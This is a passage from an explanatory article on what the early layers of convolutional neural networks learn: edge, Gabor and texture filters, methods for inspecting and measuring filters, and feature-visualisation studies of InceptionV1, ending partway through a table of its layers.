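# Edge and Texture Detectors in Convolutional Neural Networks: What the Early Layers Learn and How Reliably It Transfers

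## How a convolutional layer detects an edge, and three meanings of transfer

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer model for images and other data that lie on a grid. It slides small grids of numbers over its input and passes the results through a stack of layers. During training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers over many labelled examples until the network's outputs match the labels. When the examples are photographs, the first few layers usually come to detect edges, colour contrasts and simple textures, and later layers combine these features to detect parts and whole objects.

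Early detectors seem general, so engineers often reuse them as the base of a new network, or run a finished network in settings where nobody has tested it. Whether either step is safe depends on what the detectors compute and what has to transfer.

Vision transformers are now used alongside CNNs. They divide an image into patches and compute how strongly each patch bears on every other. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026) reports that lightweight CNNs dominate on low-power microcontrollers, the small chips inside many sensors and cameras. *MicroQonv* (Facq, Ben-Ali and Sentieys, 2026) reports that for fast object detection, the best balance of accuracy and delay comes from either YOLO26, which is fully convolutional, or RF-DETR, which is mainly a transformer, depending on the hardware.

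### One filter on one edge

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers. In an ordinary greyscale image, each number gives the brightness of one pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image has three such grids, called channels, for red, green and blue. In this input, an edge is just a place where the numbers change quickly from one pixel to the next.

A filter, or kernel, is a small grid of weights. At each position the network multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. The Sobel filter, which engineers designed by hand long before anyone trained a CNN on photographs, has these weights:

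| | left | middle | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| top row | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| middle row | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| bottom row | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The filter subtracts the brightness on its left from the brightness on its right, using three rows at once to reduce random noise. Birchfield (2026) measured the benefit on a flat, noisy patch in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook he produced with an AI model. After he scaled the filters to respond equally to a clean step, the output noise had a standard deviation of 20.93 for the single-row difference (−1, 0, 1) and 12.97 for the Sobel filter.

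When the filter lies on a vertical step, with grey level 50 on the left and 150 on the right, the top row gives −50 + 150 = 100. The middle row gives −100 + 300 = 200 and the bottom row gives 100, for a total of 400. On a uniform patch, the negative and positive weights cancel and the total is 0, whether the patch is dark or bright.

Two more operations usually follow. The network adds a bias, a single number that belongs to the filter, and then applies a rectifier (ReLU, for "rectified linear unit"), which replaces every negative value with zero. With a bias of −200 the step gives 400 − 200 = 200. The uniform patch gives −200, which the rectifier turns into 0. Suppose the image is six pixels wide, with the values 50, 50, 50, 150, 150, 150 in every row. The filter fits in four positions along it:

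| centre of the filter | column 2 | column 3 | column 4 | column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weighted sum | 0 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| with the bias of −200 | −200 | 200 | 200 | −200 |
| after the rectifier | 0 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The last line is one row of a feature map, the grid of responses that one filter gives over a whole image.

If every pixel in the example becomes 40 levels brighter, the output stays at 200 because the weights sum to zero. If the step runs from bright to dark, the weighted sum is −400 and the output is 0, so detecting that edge requires a second filter with opposite signs. A horizontal edge also gives 0. A dark-to-bright vertical step of *d* grey levels gives 4*d* − 200, so the bias makes the filter respond only to steps above 50 levels, and fog can reduce the contrast of a real edge below that.

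A diagonal boundary between the same two grey levels gives a weighted sum of 300 and an output of 100, and so does a vertical step of only 75 levels. Later layers can therefore distinguish a strong diagonal edge from a weaker vertical one only by comparing the outputs of several filters.

### From one filter to a layer

The general rule for a layer with a rectifier is

y(i, j) = max(0, b + Σ w(c, u, v) · x(c, i + u, j + v))

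Here x is the input, w the weights, b the bias, and the sum runs over every channel c and every offset (u, v) inside the filter. Strictly speaking, this is cross-correlation, since convolution in mathematics flips the filter first. The difference doesn't matter for learned weights, because training arrives at the flipped version.

A filter spans all the channels of its input. On a colour image, a "3 × 3" filter has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights but still outputs one number per position. A layer with 64 such filters has 1,728 weights and 64 biases. It turns three input channels into 64 feature maps, which become the next layer's input channels. Networks for small devices often reduce arithmetic by using a depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately, and a later step then combines the channels.

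The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves between positions. An input of width H, a filter of width K and a stride of S give ⌊(H − K)/S⌋ + 1 positions, so the six-pixel row yields four outputs at stride 1 and two at stride 2. To keep the output the same size as the input, designers surround the image with padding, usually zeros, but this can create false edges at the border. At the left margin of a uniform patch at level 150, the Sobel filter has padding under its left column and gives 600, a stronger response than the real edge produced.

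Pooling shrinks a feature map by summarising small windows of it. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window. In the example, windows of two turn the row 0, 200, 200, 0 into 200, 200. If the step moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 200, 200 and the pooled version becomes 0, 200. One of the two pooled values stays the same, so pooling gives partial tolerance to changes in position.

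Sharing one filter across all positions gives a different property, equivariance, meaning that when the edge moves, its trace in the feature map moves with it. Birchfield tested the benefit of this on 16 × 16 pixel images that contained either a plus sign or a circle. He trained two networks on shapes near the centre and tested them on shapes near the corners. The accuracy of a network without convolution, which had a separate weight for every pixel, fell from 100% to 73.3%. The CNN, which ended by taking the maximum of each feature map over the whole image, stayed at 100%. The experiment tested only a change of position, which the CNN's design handles by construction. The design gives no such protection against a change of light, season or camera.

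The receptive field of a unit is the patch of the input image that can affect it. In the first layer it is as large as the filter, here 3 × 3 pixels. Each later operation of width k adds (k − 1) times the product of all earlier strides to the field's width. A 2 × 2 pooling step with stride 2 brings the field to 4 × 4, and a second 3 × 3 convolution brings it to 8 × 8. Most of the picture therefore cannot affect a unit in the early layers, so the unit's response cannot depend on what the whole object is.

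### What training changes and what the designer fixes

The designer decides the size and number of the filters, the stride, the padding, the pooling, the kind of rectifier and the number of layers. Training sets the weights and biases. They usually start at random values. A loss function condenses the network's errors on a batch of images into one number, L, and a procedure called backpropagation works backwards through the layers to find how L would change if each weight rose slightly. Each weight then takes a small step against that slope:

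w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Because the layer applies the same filter at every position, the slope for each weight is a sum over all positions. Each term multiplies the error signal at a position by the input value the weight was applied to there. Positions where the rectifier has cut the output to zero, as on the uniform patch, contribute nothing to the change in the filter.

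None of this is specific to edges, but photographs are full of them, which is one reason training so often produces edge filters. Many networks also rescale their internal responses using means and variances that they compute from the training images and store. These normalisation statistics are not weights, but they also depend on the training data and stay fixed once the network is in use.

### The Gabor filter

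Many learned first-layer filters resemble a shape that engineers had already written down, the Gabor filter. It is a sine wave under a Gaussian envelope, which makes it a patch of stripes that fades out towards its rim:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / (2σ²)) · cos(2πx′/λ + ψ)

x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ,  y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ

Five parameters determine it:

- θ turns the filter. It gives the direction across the stripes, so θ = 0 produces vertical stripes.
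- λ is the wavelength, the distance from one light stripe to the next. A short wavelength suits fine detail, a long one broad bars.
- ψ is the phase, which slides the stripes under the envelope. At ψ = 0 a light stripe sits in the centre between dark flanks, and the filter responds best to a bar. A quarter-cycle shift puts a dark stripe beside a light one, which is the layout of the Sobel filter and responds best to an edge.
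- σ is the width of the envelope. Together with λ it determines how many stripes are visible.
- γ sets the proportions of the envelope. Below 1 it stretches the filter along its stripes.

Birchfield measured the resulting selectivity by applying filters for four orientations to bars at the same orientations. The 45-degree filter gave a response of 3,277 on the 45-degree bar, 495 on the vertical and horizontal bars, and 428 on the bar perpendicular to it. As with the Sobel filter, the response to a wrong orientation is small but not zero.

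### Simple and complex cells

Researchers found the same layout of light and dark regions in the brain before they found it in trained networks. In the late 1950s, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats, and for hours one cell barely responded to their spots of light. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, recalled that it fired vigorously when they pushed a glass slide into the projector. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the slide's edge cast on the retina, not to the black dot on the slide, and it responded only when the line was within a narrow range of orientations.

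Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, classified 303 such cells and called 233 of them simple. A simple cell has separate regions where light raises or lowers its firing. The effects of light add up within a region, the two kinds of region oppose each other, and a map of the regions predicts the cell's response to other shapes. Simple cells respond very weakly or not at all to uniform light. The Sobel filter shares all of these properties. Seventeen cells had just two regions side by side, like an edge filter, and 78 had a narrow central strip between two flanks, like a Gabor filter at phase zero. For the cells with a central strip, tilting the stimulus by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually reduced the response greatly or abolished it. The count of simple cells is uncertain because Hubel and Wiesel studied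 117 of the 233 mainly with moving stimuli and acknowledged that some might have proved complex on closer study.

The other 70 cells were complex. They also preferred one orientation, but the line could lie anywhere within a wider field, and maps made with small spots did not predict their behaviour. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell collects the output of many simple cells with the same orientation and slightly different positions. Pooling does something similar to a feature map. Kunihiko Fukushima built this scheme into the neocognitron, a layered network he published in 1980, and later CNNs kept its alternation of filtering and pooling.

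The analogy has limits. Hubel and Wiesel called their wiring schemes tentative and warned against taking them literally. Hubel added that about half of complex cells respond much better to movement in one direction than in the opposite one, which probably requires inhibition with a time delay. Perhaps 10 to 20% of cells in the primary visual cortex respond less when a line grows too long. A single filter on a still image reproduces neither the preference for direction nor the weaker response to long lines. The brain also has no evident way to copy one set of weights to every position, or to send precise error signals back through all its stages as backpropagation does.

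Comparisons with real neurons give a similar result. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, tested how well different models predicted the responses of 102 neurons in the primary visual cortex of macaques to images of textures and matched noise. A hand-built bank of oriented filters with simple-cell and complex-cell steps predicted the responses substantially better than the trained networks did. Ordinary training on labelled photographs improved predictions only modestly over random weights. That gap is narrow partly because the method fits each neuron with a weighted mixture of a great many network units. When the researchers limited the fit to a handful of units, the trained network predicted the responses clearly better than the random one, which needed hundreds of units to narrow the gap.

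A learned filter does resemble a simple cell at the first stage of processing. This is weak evidence that the rest of the network works like an animal's vision, and no evidence that the network will work in fog as an animal's vision does, or with a new camera.

### Texture, local shape and global shape

Edges carry information about both texture and shape. Averaging the feature map of a vertical-edge filter over a region measures how much vertical edge the region contains, but not where it lies. A collection of such averages, with the correlations between them, describes a texture, a surface pattern such as gravel, fur or woven cloth that stays the same when its individual stones or hairs change places. Shape depends on where the edges are. Local shape means the contours and parts within small patches, such as the curve of an ear or the corner of a window. Global shape is the arrangement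 of the whole object, such as an animal's ears above its eyes and its legs below its body.

The boundary between texture and shape depends on the size of the region one averages over. Yerxa and colleagues also used recordings from a later visual area, V4, of animals viewing photographs at different stages of "texturization". This procedure replaces a photograph with a new image whose statistics match the original's within windows of a chosen size. A window of zero leaves the photograph intact, and as the windows grow, larger and larger arrangements disappear until only the texture of the whole picture remains. A classifier could still name such an image only if it relied on texture rather than global shape.

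### Three meanings of transfer

Researchers use the word "transfer" for three different things. Reuse means keeping the learned early layers and training new later layers on a new dataset. Unchanged deployment means running the whole trained network, without retraining, in conditions that its training did not cover. The difference between the training images and the images in use is called a distribution shift. Recurrence means that the same features appear in separately trained networks. Birchfield is describing recurrence when he remarks that first-layer filters often come to look like edge and blob detectors whatever the task. Recurrence does not guarantee that reuse or unchanged deployment will work.

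A toy example distinguishes them. A machine sorts cards with either upright or level stripes, which alternate between grey values of 50 and 150. Its network has two filters, the Sobel filter and the same filter rotated 90 degrees, each with a bias of −200 and a rectifier. The last layer sums the vertical-edge map, subtracts the sum of the horizontal-edge map, and outputs "upright" if the result is positive. A card that produces 200 at ten positions in the vertical-edge map and zero everywhere in the horizontal-edge map scores +2,000.

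A second plant mounts its camera sideways, so upright stripes appear level in its images. Unchanged deployment fails, because the same card now scores −2,000 and every answer is wrong. Reuse works, because both filters still mark the edges correctly and a new last layer only has to reverse two signs. Recurrence may hold too. If the second plant trained its own network from scratch and arrived at the same pair of filters, an engineer comparing the two first layers would find them identical and have no warning of the failure.

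Deployment can also succeed without recurrence. Suppose the first plant trains two networks. One learns only the vertical filter and outputs "upright" when that filter responds. The other learns only the horizontal filter and outputs "upright" when that filter does not respond. Both sort correctly at a third plant, where the camera is the right way up, although they have no filter in common.

Reuse fails if the new task needs information that the early layers have discarded. Suppose the second plant sorts blank cards by their shade of grey, and each card fills the picture. Both filters give 0 on any uniform patch, so the later layers receive the same input for a pale card as for a dark one, and retraining those layers cannot separate the two. This would be true even if every network trained to sort stripes had the same two filters. Real first layers have dozens of filters, including some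 for colour and brightness, so they are unlikely to lose this much information. They could still lose some of it in the same way, and a picture of the filters would not show the loss.

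## Inspecting the filters of the first layer

The weights of the first layer multiply pixels directly, so an engineer can view them as small pictures. This takes a few minutes and needs no test images. It can show that training went badly or that the weights failed to load, and it gives a rough idea of the edges and colours available to later layers.

### Plotting and sorting the weights

For a network that takes colour images, the procedure is as follows:

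1. Read out the weights of the first convolutional layer.
2. Draw each filter as a small colour image, with its weights for the red, green and blue channels as the three colour values. Set zero to mid-grey, so that positive weights look brighter than grey and negative weights look darker.
3. Draw the whole set twice. In one version, stretch every filter to full contrast, which makes its shape easy to see. In the other, use a single scale for the layer. A filter with weights close to zero can look like vivid noise when stretched, but on the common scale it is a blank grey square.
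4. Sort the filters into oriented edge filters, colour-contrast filters and noise.
5. Compute numerical checks of sparsity and diversity. These matter most for small filters. An 11 × 11 filter has 121 positions and shows its stripes plainly, but a 3 × 3 filter gives the eye only nine squares to judge.

For the sorting, it helps to have definitions that do not depend on taste. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, took theirs from the study of nerve cells. A unit is spatially opponent if a stimulus in one part of its field excites it and a stimulus in another part inhibits it. It is spectrally opponent if some wavelengths excite it and others inhibit it. In a first-layer filter, both properties follow from the weights. The table gives the weighted sums of three simple 3 × 3 filters, before any bias or rectifier,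 with colours written as red, green and blue levels:

| filter | grey step, from 50 to 150 | uniform reddish patch (150, 50, 50) | step from green (50, 150, 50) to red (150, 50, 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel weights in all three channels | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 everywhere in red, −1 everywhere in green, 0 in blue | 0 | 900 | −300 or 300, depending on position |
| Sobel weights in red, the same with opposite signs in green, 0 in blue | 0 | 0 | 800 |

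The top row is a plain edge filter, which misses a border between two colours of equal total brightness. The middle row is a colour-contrast filter with no orientation, which would appear in the plot as a coloured blob. The bottom row is both oriented and coloured, and it responds to the colour border but not to the grey one. Neuroscientists call cells of this type double opponent. Real filters often fall between these cases, so it makes sense to record orientation and colour separately. The remaining filters are noise, in which neighbouring weights vary independently, with no direction and no consistent colour.

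### AlexNet's first layer

The best-known picture of a first layer comes from AlexNet, the CNN that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The competition supplied about 1.2 million training images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks of this type. Its five highest-ranked labels did not include the correct one for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

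AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels, with 363 weights each. The weights began as random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.01, so any pattern in the finished filters came from training. After about 90 passes through the training photographs, the plotted filters showed stripes of many orientations and widths, along with blobs of various colours.

The designers had split the network across two graphics processors, with 48 of these filters on each, and had restricted the connections between the two halves. The plot also showed that the filters on one processor were largely without colour, while those on the other were largely specific to certain colours. This odd division appeared in every training run, whatever the random starting weights, although which processor held the colour filters could vary.

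This separation recurs largely because of how the layers are connected. A block of colourless filters is therefore not a fault in itself, and an inspector needs to know how a layer connects to the next one before calling its mixture of filters unusual. Other networks do not separate edge and colour information. Harris and colleagues point out that the two are mixed in the first layer of ZFNet, a close successor of AlexNet.

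Large filters like these look smooth in a well-trained layer. They cover a range of orientations and stripe widths, some show colour contrasts, and few are blank or noisy.

### Why photographs produce edge filters

Labels are not necessary for any of this. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, showed that an algorithm could arrive at very similar filters from unlabelled photographs. They described each image patch I as a weighted sum of basis functions φ, which are small fixed patterns:

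I(x, y) ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

The patterns stay the same for all patches, while the coefficients a change from one patch to the next. The algorithm looks for the patterns and coefficients that minimise

E = Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes spreading the description over many coefficients, λ sets the weight of that penalty, and σ is a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field tried −exp(−x²), log(1 + x²) and |x| for S, and all three gave similar results.

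Two descriptions, one with coefficients 1 and 1 and the other with 1.41 and 0, have the same sum of squares. With S = log(1 + x²) and σ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39 for the first and 1.10 for the second. The algorithm therefore favours patterns that allow sparse descriptions, meaning ones with a few large coefficients and the rest near zero.

Learning alternates between two steps. For each patch, the algorithm holds the patterns fixed and finds the coefficients that minimise E. After every 100 patches it adjusts the patterns by

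Δφᵢ = η ⟨aᵢ (I − Î)⟩

where Î is the reconstructed patch, η is the learning rate and the brackets denote an average over the patches. Each pattern moves towards whatever the reconstruction missed while that pattern was in use.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns, all random at the start, on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of nature in the American Northwest. After about 400,000 patches, the vast majority of the patterns had become small, oriented groups of stripes at various scales. They resembled the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex but were somewhat stubbier, with an average length-to-width ratio of 1.3, compared with about 2 for the cells.

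Two of their comparisons help to explain the result. When they gave the same algorithm artificial images made of scattered single pixels, it learned single pixels, and when they gave it images made of gratings, it learned gratings, so the method does not produce edge filters regardless of its input. They also computed the principal components of natural image patches, which are patterns ordered by how much variance they capture. Most of these spread over the whole patch and looked nothing like the receptive fields of cortical cells. Images with the same spectrum but scrambled phases, which have no real edges, gave components that looked identical, because principal components depend only on how pairs of pixels vary together, while a line or an edge is a relation among many pixels.

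Supervised training also produces similar filters, as in AlexNet, which was trained with labels and no sparseness penalty. Harris and colleagues list further cases, including a 1988 network by Lehky and Sejnowski that learned by backpropagation to judge the curvature of computer-generated surfaces, and a 1997 method by Bell and Sejnowski that separated natural scenes into independent components. Both developed orientation-selective units. The methods have little in common except that their images contain oriented structure, which is the most likely reason for the similar filters.

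Edge filters are poor evidence that a network has learned its task. In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) trained VGG-11 on ImageNet with randomly assigned labels, which carried no information about the objects in the images. In the layers after the first, where they compared networks most closely, the main patterns among the spatial filters were nearly the same as with correct labels.

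### Measuring sparsity, redundancy and randomness

A few hundred tiny filters are hard to judge by eye. *CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) defines measures that need only the weights. It counts each 3 × 3 slice as a separate filter, so a first layer with 64 filters over three colour channels has 192 slices.

Sparsity is the share of slices in a layer L whose weights are all close to zero:

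S(L) = (number of slices with every |w| ≤ ε₀) / (c_in · c_out)

Here ε₀ is a small threshold, and c_in and c_out are the numbers of input and output channels. Such slices produce almost no output for any image.

To measure diversity, Gavrikov and Keuper write each slice as a row of nine numbers, subtract the column means, and compute the principal components of the resulting table. (Olshausen and Field had applied the same tool to image patches. Here it describes the filters.) This gives nine basic 3 × 3 patterns and, for each, the share âᵢ of the variance that it explains. The entropy of those shares is

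H = −Σᵢ âᵢ log₁₀ âᵢ

If every slice is a stronger or weaker copy of one pattern, H is 0. If two patterns explain half the variance each, H is 0.30, and nine equal patterns give the maximum of 0.95. A very high value is a bad sign, because random numbers have no preferred pattern. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore drew sets of random slices, 1,000 sets for each of many sizes, and fitted a curve to the lowest entropy they saw at each size n:

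T_H(n) = 1.26 / (1 + exp(−0.89 (log₂ n − 2.30))) − 0.31

A layer is classed as random if its entropy is above a threshold, which is 0.94 for the 192 slices in the example. The measure means little when there are few slices, so it should not be used to judge a greyscale first layer with eight filters.

| condition of the layer | in the plot | in the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| healthy | varied, smooth patterns | H fairly high but below T_H, S close to 0 |
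| untrained or barely trained | noise in most filters | H above T_H, S close to 0 |
| redundant | one pattern repeated at different strengths | H close to 0 |
| many dead filters | grey squares on the common scale | high S |

The check for randomness can reveal models whose trained weights failed to load. Gavrikov and Keuper followed one small network through training and saw that its filters started with bell-shaped distributions along every component, then moved away from them. They used this to find models in their own collection that had failed to load their trained weights.

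Redundancy and dead filters have no comparable cut-offs. Across the whole collection, H averaged 0.69, the value that about five equally strong patterns would give, and fell from 0.75 at the start of the networks to 0.5 at the end. S averaged 0.12, but 56.5% of layers were below 0.01 and 9.9% were above 0.5. The most extreme values of S occurred in the first tenth of the networks. Gavrikov and Keuper advise setting the limits case by case, which in practice means comparing a layer with the same layer in other networks of the same design.

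A network's first layer can also pass inspection when later layers fail. Gavrikov and Keuper deliberately trained networks that were far too large for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes. In those networks, sparsity rose with depth, and entropy fell almost to zero in the deeper layers. ImageNet networks trained to withstand small image changes designed to mislead them had almost no sparse filters in their deeper layers and more varied filters throughout. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that degenerate filters make a network less robust, but their comparison shows only a correlation, because nobody repaired an ordinary network's filters and then tested it again.

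Sparsity also doesn't reveal one kind of dead filter. On an image with grey levels from 0 to 255, the Sobel filter can reach a weighted sum of at most 4 × 255 = 1,020. If training leaves it with a bias of −1,100, the rectifier outputs zero on every image, although the weights still look like a perfect edge detector. Finding such filters requires checking the biases and any stored normalisation statistics as well as the weights, or running images through the layer and looking for feature maps that are always empty.

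### How much filters differ between networks

The collection behind these figures holds 1,464,797,156 slices from 647 publicly available models. The models cover 11 tasks and 71 training datasets, which Gavrikov and Keuper sorted into 16 visual categories such as natural scenes, medical scans, seismic data and astronomy. To compare two groups, they first divided each slice by its largest absolute weight, so that only its shape counted. They then expressed all slices in terms of the nine principal components and compared the two groups' distributions along each one. The drift between groups P and Q is

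D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ âᵢ [KL(Pᵢ‖Qᵢ) + KL(Qᵢ‖Pᵢ)], with KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Adding it in both directions makes the measure symmetric, and the factor âᵢ gives more weight to components that explain more of the variance.

Filters differed little between most image domains. Networks of the same family trained on the same task were almost indistinguishable by this measure, even when their training images were quite different. Medical images stood out, but the networks trained on them had very many sparse filters in the last 80% of their depth. Two other outliers, "plants" and "textures", contained only one model each. The "textures" model was a discriminator, the half of an image-generating system that learns to tell real pictures from generated ones, and discriminators in general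 had filters close to random.

Gavrikov and Keuper found that classifiers differed from one another most in their first and last layers. This was surprising because researchers had commonly held that early layers are much alike and that networks diverge only later, as they specialise. The comparison excluded their deliberately oversized networks, so those cannot be the cause. Object detection networks differed only near the beginning.

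This is compatible with the familiar picture, because two first layers can both consist of edges and blobs and still differ in how many they have of each orientation or in how sharp they are. The collection contains only 3 × 3 filters, so it excludes AlexNet's 11 × 11 filters and the first layer of any other network that starts with a larger filter. For such networks, the "first" layer in the comparison is really the first 3 × 3 layer. Gavrikov and Keuper take the finding as a reason to reconsider the usual advice to freeze a classifier's early layers when retraining it. But drift measures differences in shape, not accuracy, so that advice needs to be tested on new data.

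Gavrikov and Keuper list several limitations. Classifiers and natural photographs dominate the collection, with 355 of the 647 models trained as ImageNet classifiers. Some categories overlap, so one task may appear with only one sort of image. Many models also contain degenerate layers, which distort the comparisons. This last problem is serious because they attribute most of the drift they find to degeneration. When they removed the degenerate layers and repeated the analysis, they found no clear relation between degeneration and drift, and they suspect that their thresholds were at fault. The finding that drift between domains is small is solid, but their explanation for the exceptions remains a guess until someone finds better thresholds.

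### Eight filters in place of thousands

If filters are so alike, a few standard shapes might replace them all. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) tests this in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a modern CNN. In each of the network's 18 blocks, a 7 × 7 depthwise convolution does all the spatial filtering, and separate weights then mix the channels. The experiment concerns these blocks and does not change the network's first layer, which cuts the image into small patches.

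Babaiee and Kiasari had found the eight shapes in earlier work with other colleagues. They trained a small network to compress each learned filter into a single number, sampled values of that number to generate candidate shapes, and replaced every learned filter with its closest candidate. Then they removed candidates one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy held steady until eight shapes remained, then dropped when they removed more.

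Seven of the eight are close to a Gaussian blur or to a difference taken across one:

- Four are very fine edge filters, for left, right, up and down, each about half a pixel or slightly more off centre.
- Two are broader, centred edge filters, one horizontal and one vertical.
- One is a plain Gaussian blob, which smooths the image.

The eighth filter sharpens the image by subtracting a blurred second derivative from it. None of the filters is diagonal, but a network can still build a diagonal response from them, because the slope of brightness in any direction φ is cos φ times the horizontal slope plus sin φ times the vertical slope. Lindeberg and colleagues note that this relation holds only loosely for these filters, since each depthwise filter works on a different channel.

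They then wrote each shape as an exact formula, fitted the formulas to the learned filters in six different ways, and ran the network on ImageNet:

| filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | training of the other weights | accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| original, all learned | yes | 82.79% |
| the eight extracted filters, frozen | yes | 82.70% |
| eight idealised filters, frozen | yes | 82.55% |
| eight idealised filters in a finished network | none after the swap | 65.70% at best |

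The first three figures are averages over three runs. The last comes from the best of the six fits, which also gave 82.55% with training. The worst fit reached 60.97%.

Lindeberg and colleagues do not separately explain the gap of about 17 points, but it may arise because the other weights in the swapped network are not retrained. Each idealised filter is only the nearest match to the filter it replaces, even after the best rescaling, so its responses are slightly wrong, and the weights that mix the channels are still tuned to the old responses. The error then passes through up to 17 more blocks, each of which adds a small error. In the frozen runs, the other weights had 300 passes through the training images to adjust to the filters they were given. This suggests that the exact shape of a filter matters little if the rest of the network can adapt to it, but a great deal if the rest is fixed.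 There is a similar difference between reusing early layers in a network that is then trained and deploying a network unchanged.

In the frozen runs, the other weights started from a pre-trained network, and a fully trained network had already determined which of the eight shapes went into which channel. The result therefore shows that eight shapes are enough for this network on ImageNet, but not whether anyone could have assigned the shapes to channels without training the full network first.

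When Lindeberg and colleagues let training adjust the widths of the idealised filters, accuracy rose only to 82.61%. In that run, 4,176 of the 6,624 depthwise filters (63%) were Gaussian blobs, and only 23% were edge filters of any sort.

### How the network uses its filters

Since every block has the same eight shapes, the blocks must differ mostly in how they mix the channels. Guth and Ménard reached a similar view with a different design. They fixed all the spatial filters to a standard set, trained only the mixing weights, and recovered most of the original accuracy. They also cite work by Cazenavette and colleagues, who left the spatial filters at their random starting values and got similar performance by training only the mixing. An accurate network can therefore contain a layer that looks like pure noise. In an ordinary network, where training could change the filters, noise is still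 a reason to look into what went wrong.

A plot of the first layer leaves out the mixing, so it cannot show whether later layers use an edge filter for shape or for texture. It also does not show which filters the network depends on. Finding that out requires removing a filter and measuring the loss of accuracy, as Babaiee and Kiasari did in their search for the eight shapes, and the result holds only for the images tested.

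## Identifying what the next layers detect: lines, curves, textures and boundaries

From the second layer on, a filter's weights multiply feature maps instead of pixels, so plotting them no longer shows the pattern the filter detects. A 3 × 3 filter over 64 feature maps has 576 weights, nine for each map, and each group of nine can be interpreted only if one already knows what its map detects. Researchers therefore have to test a later unit to find out what it responds to.

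The best-studied example is InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, a 2014 CNN trained on ImageNet. In the Circuits project, a series of articles that began in 2020, researchers tried to explain this network part by part. They started by sorting all 1,056 units in its first five layers into families, where a unit is one whole feature map.

### Four ways to test a unit

The simplest method is to run many photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most strongly. These examples show which real images the unit responds to, but they don't separate the cause of a response from features that happen to accompany it. For example, one unit in the fifth layer responded strongly to many pictures of clocks, but further tests showed that it detects curves, such as a clock's round rim. The strongest examples also leave out images that activate the unit weakly, which may show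 something quite different. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, therefore divided each range of responses into ten equal intervals and drew images at random from every one.

Feature visualisation creates an image for the unit instead of searching for one. It starts from random noise and changes the pixels x in small steps that raise the unit's response a:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

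This is the training rule applied to the image instead of the weights, with a plus sign because the aim is to increase the unit's response. Every change to the noise is made because it raises that response, so the method gives better evidence of what causes the unit to respond than a search through photographs does. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) explains that the plain version fails because the image fills with fine, meaningless patterns that excite the unit but never occur in real life. Strides and pooling seem to be partly responsible, because they leave checkerboard patterns in the gradients.

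The usual ways to reduce the noise have drawbacks. A penalty on fine detail also suppresses real edges. Shifting, rotating or scaling the image slightly before each step does less damage. A second model that has learned what photographs look like gives the most realistic results, but it may be unclear which details come from the unit and which from the second model.

Even a clean generated image may show only one of the things that activate a unit. For a unit in the sixth layer, the method produced an image resembling the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. Olah and colleagues then generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to the texture of fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture were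 close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) shows that someone with access to a network can add a small circuit that makes its feature visualisations show any pattern, such as the Mona Lisa, while its ImageNet accuracy stays the same. Even a network that nobody has tampered with processes these artificial images largely along different internal paths from natural ones. An optimised image is therefore best treated as a guess about what the unit detects, which still needs to be tested.

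Researchers can test a detector by drawing simple patterns, varying one property at a time and plotting the response as a tuning curve. Hubel and Wiesel did much the same when they tilted lines in front of a cat. The method covers only the properties that someone thought to vary, and drawings lack the clutter of photographs. Drawings can also produce unnaturally strong responses. For example, some drawn curves pushed a curve detector to 24 standard deviations above its average response to photographs.

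Finally, one can examine the weights that connect a unit to the previous layer to see how it computes its response. For a given photograph, multiplying each weight by the response it applies to shows which lower units contributed. This interpretation can be no more accurate than the labels on those lower units. Interpreting weights across several layers also requires leaving out the rectifiers in between, and Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* that this approximates the real network poorly.

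Converting a network to another software framework is also a risk. Gorton found that a published conversion of InceptionV1 differed slightly from the original in one normalisation step, and that this significantly changed the network's behaviour.

### The first five layers of InceptionV1

| layer | units | typical detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (conv2d0) | 64 | Gabor filters, colour contrasts |
| 2 (conv2d1) | 64 | edges regardless of polarity, colour contrasts that tolerate more variation, coarse patterns |
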